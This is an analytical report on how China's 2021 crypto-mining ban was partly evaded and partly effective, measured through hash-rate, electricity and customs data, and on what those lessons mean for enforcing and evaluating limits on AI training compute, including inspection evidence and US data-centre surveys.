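An evaluator of a restriction has to ask separately whether operators obeyed it, whether the restricted activity shrank in the country, and whether it shrank worldwide. If a country forbids large training runs and its developers rent clusters abroad instead, everyone has obeyed the rule and training has shrunk in that country, but the world's training compute may be the same as before. China's ban on cryptocurrency mining, which provinces began enforcing in spring 2021, is the best-documented case for all three questions.

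### Locating miners by their hash rate

The usual measure of mining is the hash rate, the number of mining calculations that machines perform each second. Bitcoin's hash rate is given in EH/s (10^18 calculations a second). Anyone can estimate the network's total from its public record, but working out which countries the machines are in is harder. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) relies on mining pools, which see the internet address of every miner that connects to them. Rauchs, who led the Centre's work on digital assets, said its partner pools covered about 37% of the network.

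| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | About 0 | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share had fallen by 30 percentage points before the ban, so using 2019 as the baseline would overstate the ban's effect.

The zero in August is also doubtful. In September China's reported hash rate jumped to 30 EH/s, 22% of the world total, and nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Centre thinks it more likely that many miners never stopped, but first used foreign proxy servers to appear to be elsewhere and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. The same data placed 3% of world mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, though the Centre knew of no significant mining in either country.

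Interviews support this explanation. Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground* quotes a miner who moved his company's machines to North America but kept 20 of his own in five rural places, with only a few in each house so that their electricity use would not stand out. He said others ran machines inside factories and bought the factories' spare power. The authorities looked for unusual electricity consumption and for internet addresses that connected to mining pools.

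Miners therefore only partly obeyed the ban. The Centre's figures imply that the whole network ran at 149 EH/s in January 2021. If it was about the same size in April, China had roughly 69 EH/s before the ban. In January 2022 China had 40 EH/s, about 40% less.

Bitcoin's worldwide hash rate can be estimated without location data. It dropped to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, but recovered to 194 EH/s by 21 December and reached a record 248 EH/s the following February. By this measure, the ban reduced mining worldwide for about half a year. Bitcoin's design encouraged the recovery, because the network pays out a fixed number of new coins however many machines compete for them. When Chinese miners switched off, every other machine earned more, and it became profitable to add new ones. Limiting some AI developers would not automatically raise the earnings of others in this way, although developers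 abroad might win customers from those under a limit.

### What the electricity records show

Miners can disguise their internet addresses, but they need electricity to operate. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, therefore measured the ban's effect on electricity use. They used the Cambridge location data only to identify the four provinces with about 90% of China's mining: Inner Mongolia, Sichuan, Xinjiang and Yunnan. Moderate errors in those data would not change the list.

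The study compares monthly electricity consumption in these provinces and in the rest of China from January 2018 to July 2023. It subtracts the change in the other provinces after May 2021 from the change in the mining provinces, and attributes the difference to the ban. This is valid only if consumption in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the ban, as it did in the year before. The calculation also adjusts for weather, seasons and each province's own trend.

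Electricity consumption fell by 1,170 GWh a month, or 5%, in the average mining province. Together, the four provinces used 4,679 GWh less a month, equivalent to 0.59% of China's consumption or an average load of 6.4 GW. The result held when George and colleagues accounted for COVID-19 restrictions and for the warnings that some provinces received about their energy targets in June 2021.

The estimate may be somewhat high. George and colleagues cite engineering estimates that Bitcoin mining worldwide uses as much electricity as the Netherlands, about 110 TWh a year. China's 46% share would be 51 TWh, but the measured fall is 56 TWh a year. Some mining continued, so the fall should have been smaller than 51 TWh, unless other cryptocurrencies account for the difference.

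Sichuan's consumption did not fall. The study suggests that miners there could use small off-grid hydropower dams, and that the provincial government was slower to enforce the ban. A national average can hide a province where a rule had little effect.

The decline in mining also cut fossil-fuel generation in the four Chinese provinces by 5.5%, which lowered the country's carbon emissions by about 0.35%. Fossil-fuel generation fell even in Yunnan, where most electricity is renewable. When miners use hydropower, other customers may have to use coal.

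### Where the machines went

George and colleagues used customs records to track the equipment. After the ban, China's exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose by 30% relative to exports of similar electronics, mostly because of sales to the United States. American imports of mining machines rose by 58% relative to similar products. The machines went largely to states that already had big mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

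Electricity use then rose by 416 GWh a month in each of the five main American mining states. All the increase came from businesses, not households. Much of the extra power came from old coal plants, which ran 1.8 hours a day longer in mining states while similar plants elsewhere were closing.

The study concludes that relocation cancelled 31% of the ban's effect on electricity use, but that figure depends on the method:

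| Comparison | Fall in China, GWh a month | Rise in the US, GWh a month | Share cancelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries in one calculation (the study's 31%) | 6,768 | 2,095 | 31% |
| Each country calculated separately | 4,679 | 2,078 | 44% |
| US compared with other countries, without adjusting for weather | 4,679 | 8,034 | Over 100% |

George and colleagues consider the last American figure large, and it is the least reliable of the three. The first two cover only five American states and no other country. The study found no clear rise in electricity use in the other mining countries, but Kazakhstan's share of the world hash rate more than doubled between April and August 2021. One-third is therefore probably closer to the minimum than to the most likely value.

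### What miners did after Ethereum dropped mining

On 15 September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, replaced proof-of-work mining with proof of stake. Compliance was complete because the network stopped accepting miners' results. The event is a useful comparison for limits on AI compute because Ethereum's miners, unlike Bitcoin's, had graphics processors that could do other work.

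George and colleagues compared hourly American electricity use just before and after the change, allowing for weather and for daily and weekly patterns. They found a drop of 6.8 to 16.6 GWh an hour, or 1.3 to 3.2%, depending on how many days they included. The drop was larger in regions with more Ethereum computers, as expected.

However, such a large drop is hard to believe. Even the lowest figure amounts to 60 TWh a year in the United States alone. According to the same study, Ethereum mining worldwide used about as much energy as Paraguay or Ghana, and Ghana uses only around 20 TWh of electricity a year. The calculation probably picked up something else that happened in mid-September.

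The evidence on the machines is better. Mining of several other cryptocurrencies jumped within a day, while Bitcoin mining did not change. George and colleagues put the total increase across five currencies at 245 trillion calculations a second, about 30% of Ethereum's earlier rate of 830 trillion. That total includes 60 trillion for Litecoin and Dogecoin, but little of this part can have come from Ethereum's processors, because miners mostly produce those two currencies on specialised machines. George and colleagues also acknowledge that the calculations differ in difficulty from one currency to another. Ethereum Classic, whose calculation is nearly the same as Ethereum's, gained 140 trillion, or 17% of Ethereum's earlier rate. Some owners may have sold their processors for other uses later, which a comparison over a few days would miss.

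Chip owners could respond to a limit on AI training by using their chips for inference instead, which would not breach it. The chips would still use power, so someone who judged the limit by electricity consumption might conclude that it had achieved nothing.

### Mining in China today

The latest estimate comes from Luxor, a company that sells equipment and services to miners. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) ranks China third in mid-2026, behind the United States and Russia, with 12.2% of Bitcoin's hash rate, or 115 EH/s. Luxor had estimated 145 EH/s, or 14.1%, in late 2025 (Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025)). Its figures combine pool data with machine sales and the software that miners install, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). They therefore depend less on internet addresses than Cambridge's figures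 do, but the two sets are not strictly comparable. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) notes that most of the industry already accepted that mining had never entirely left China.

Whether the ban still works depends on the measure:

- China's share of world mining is about a quarter of what it was in April 2021.
- Its hash rate is about two thirds higher than the 69 EH/s estimated above, because machines have become much faster.
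- Its electricity use for mining is probably about half the earlier level or less. At an assumed 20 to 30 joules per trillion calculations, 115 EH/s draws 2.3 to 3.5 GW, compared with the 6.4 GW that the ban removed.

A limit on AI clusters would run into the same problem, since chips also improve every year. The law should state whether success means less power, less compute or a smaller share of the world total.

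Philpot attributes the recent decline in China's Bitcoin mining partly to enforcement in Xinjiang, but Bitcoin's price had also fallen by about half, and mining across the whole network was 12% below its December 2025 peak. In the latest quarter, mining fell by 4% in China and by 8% in the United States, which has no ban. Over a full year, though, it fell by 8% in China and rose by 7% in the United States, so enforcement may have had some effect. A country that had banned mining in January 2026 could have credited its ban with a decline that low prices were causing everywhere.

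Venezuela confirmed its own ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hash rate rose by a fifth in three months. Philpot cites a specialist who says the state runs most of the machines and that the crackdown targets private miners on the household grid. An AI limit with an exemption for government projects could produce the same pattern, and outsiders would struggle to tell lawful growth from breaches.

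### What inspectors can see

Finding a large AI site is much easier than finding out what it computes.

| Evidence | Does it reveal a large site? | Does it reveal training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid connections and meters | Yes, unless the site makes its own power | At most a hint, from swings in the load |
| Site register | Yes, if the operator registers | Only if the operator declares it |
| Satellite images | Yes, with a rough estimate of power | No |
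| Chip sales and customs records | They reveal who bought the chips, but not always where they are | No |
| Operator's job records | Yes | Yes, if they are complete and true |

Grid records are the best starting point because the grid company needs them anyway. They can also help to tell an AI site from a cryptocurrency mine. Luxor's chief operating officer says in Philpot's article that miners can switch off instantly when power is short, which AI sites can't yet do. Luxor has an interest in praising miners' flexibility, but the claim is plausible because an idle hour costs an AI operator far more than it costs a miner.

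Satellite images show buildings, substations and cooling equipment, even where the local authorities don't cooperate. Epoch AI gives a margin of error of a factor of 1.4 for its own estimates, so a site estimated at 60 MW could draw anywhere from 43 to 84 MW. Such an estimate justifies a visit to the site but does not prove a breach of a 50 MW limit.

Sales records work best when customs officers can tell the relevant goods from others. George and colleagues could track US imports of mining machines because a customs ruling had assigned two brands to a specific ten-digit code. A separate code for AI chips and the servers that contain them would let officials compare imports with the chips on the register. Buyers can resell chips, so the authority would also need notice of each transfer.

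Job records are the only source in the table that shows a site is training a model. They come from the operator, so inspectors have to check them against something the operator doesn't control. Suppose a 100 MW site with H100s uses 216 GWh of electricity in 90 days. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is about 154 million chip-hours. If the job records account for only 100 million, the remaining 54 million could have performed about 8 x 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The operator might have a good explanation, such as idle chips that still draw some power, but inspectors would know to ask about the gap. The method fails if the operator records a training run as inference. Inspectors would then have to sample individual jobs or interview staff, or be present permanently, as in MIRI's proposal for monitored sites.

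### The American survey of miners and its successors

In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects statistics for the US Department of Energy, asked for emergency approval to survey cryptocurrency miners and received it within days. The mandatory monthly survey went to 82 companies, according to Fortune (2024).

On 22 February the mining company Riot Platforms and an industry association, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued over the survey. The agency had justified the emergency by citing the rising price of Bitcoin, which might encourage mining, and a cold spell that had strained the grid. The plaintiffs replied that miners are among the first to switch off in a cold spell. On 23 February a judge suspended the survey for the plaintiffs and the association's members. The agency then gave up the emergency procedure, and in a settlement on 1 March it agreed to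 destroy the answers it had already received (Baker McKenzie, *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey*, 2024).

The dispute was over the agency skipping public consultation, and the court never decided whether the government may ask miners about their electricity use. The settlement left the agency free to try again through the normal process. An authority that wants data before a limit takes effect should start early, since an emergency survey may leave it with no data.

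The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was more cautious with data centres. In March 2026, it announced three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). It asked each of the 196 companies it had identified to report on at least one site, so a company could leave out its largest. In a reply to Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, the agency promised a mandatory survey after public consultation (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

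That proposal came on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that about 1,400 respondents would have to complete the survey every year for data centres of 1 MW or more, and that the public can comment until 26 January 2027. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report drawing on American coverage, adds that the survey would start in 2027 and include campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. It also reports that federal energy regulators have approved a register of electricity users of 50 MW or more.

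With a 1 MW threshold, the survey would easily cover every site that matters for a training limit, since a megawatt of H100s can perform only 2.2 x 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. But its stated subject is energy, so unless the final form also asks about chips and their use, it will show officials which sites to inspect without recording what training happens there. A drafter should also check whether enforcement officials may see individual answers, because statistical agencies often promise to keep them confidential.

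A bill in Congress would require yearly environmental reports from AI sites above 50 MW, including all connected facilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that the bill covers both training and inference. The Environmental Protection Agency could fine an operator whose report was six months late, which is enough time to complete two 90-day training runs, but the bill does not specify the amount.

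The Texas audit has collected more information than any of these federal efforts. Its survey went to 461 projects, of which 247 had requested at least 75 MW and the rest between 25 and 75 MW (KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026)). KEDT reports that few developers have agreed to publication, which the grid operator suspects is partly because they do not want to reveal exact locations, and that it now asks only for the county. An inspector would still need the exact location.

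### Could AI clusters hide or move as mines did?

The miner who spread 20 machines over five places probably used about 12 kW in each. A cluster at the sample definition's threshold has 30,000 H100s and draws 42 MW, so splitting it the same way would take about 3,500 places. A large training run could not work that way, because its chips, unlike mining machines, depend on fast links. Training across several large sites is more feasible, and it weakens any limit that applies to each site separately.

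A cryptocurrency miner has to stay in contact with a pool or the network to get paid, and Chinese inspectors looked for that traffic. A training cluster can do all its work internally, so inspectors would have to rely more on evidence from power use, buildings and chip sales.

AI clusters have far fewer owners than cryptocurrency mines. Russia may have 300,000 miners, whereas 30,000 H100s cost about $1 billion, which few organisations can afford. An authority could therefore know every owner by name. However, each breach would matter more. A mining ban that a fifth of miners ignore still removes most of the electricity use, but a cap meant to prevent dangerous models may fail entirely if one developer in fifty secretly exceeds it.

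In the short term, moving is more expensive for AI data centres than for miners. George and colleagues point out that miners often use containers they can relocate quickly, while AI data centres need elaborate cooling and fibre-optic connections. The chips are easy enough to ship, but they lose value until a new building is ready. At the depreciation rate used earlier, the $2.5 billion of H100s at a 100 MW site would lose about $310 million in value over six months. An owner would accept that loss only if the limit were severe and likely to last.

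George and colleagues warn that cloud companies can shift AI jobs between sites around the world without moving any chips. This is easiest for inference, but a developer could also rent a large foreign cluster for its next training run, if one is free. An authority that looked only at domestic sites would miss this shift, as in the case of the Chinese firms whose sister companies expanded under energy quotas.

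New projects are the easiest to relocate because nobody has built anything yet. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had few large data centres when Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019. It has since become one of the main data-centre regions in Southeast Asia, and it is close enough to serve customers in Singapore over short fibre links. The pause can't explain all of this growth. Johor has cheaper land and power, demand for AI computing rose almost everywhere after 2022, and developers kept building there after Singapore reopened applications. Still, a limit in one small jurisdiction with a willing neighbour will probably shift much of the new construction across the border.

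A mining site can also switch to AI computing without moving. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and that such conversions account for part of the decline in American mining. A mining restriction that pushed sites to convert would reduce mining and increase AI capacity, with little change in their power use.

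### Measuring a limit on AI training

The Singapore study's method would not work well for AI. A 100 MW cluster uses about 73 GWh a month, or 0.3% of what an average Chinese mining province consumed before the ban, so the authority could not tell from monthly provincial statistics whether the cluster had closed. Because there are so few clusters, the authority would do better to count them individually.

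An evaluation of a limit would have to start measuring computing capacity before the limit takes effect, and estimate how fast capacity would have grown without it. Capacity at the world's largest site has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. Suppose a country's capacity had been growing at that rate and only doubles in the first year of a limit. It is then 39% lower than it would otherwise have been. If chips were scarce or investors lost interest that year, the limit would not have caused all of that shortfall. Comparing the country with similar ones that have no limit can help separate these causes, provided its projects have not moved to them. If they have, the comparison counts each relocated project twice, once as a loss at home and once as growth abroad, and makes the limit look more effective than it was.

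To measure a restriction's worldwide effect, the authority could require domestic developers to report every large training run, wherever it takes place. These reports would not cover foreign competitors that grew because the restriction held domestic firms back. To track them, the authority would need satellite estimates, chip makers' sales figures or an agreement with other governments to exchange reports.
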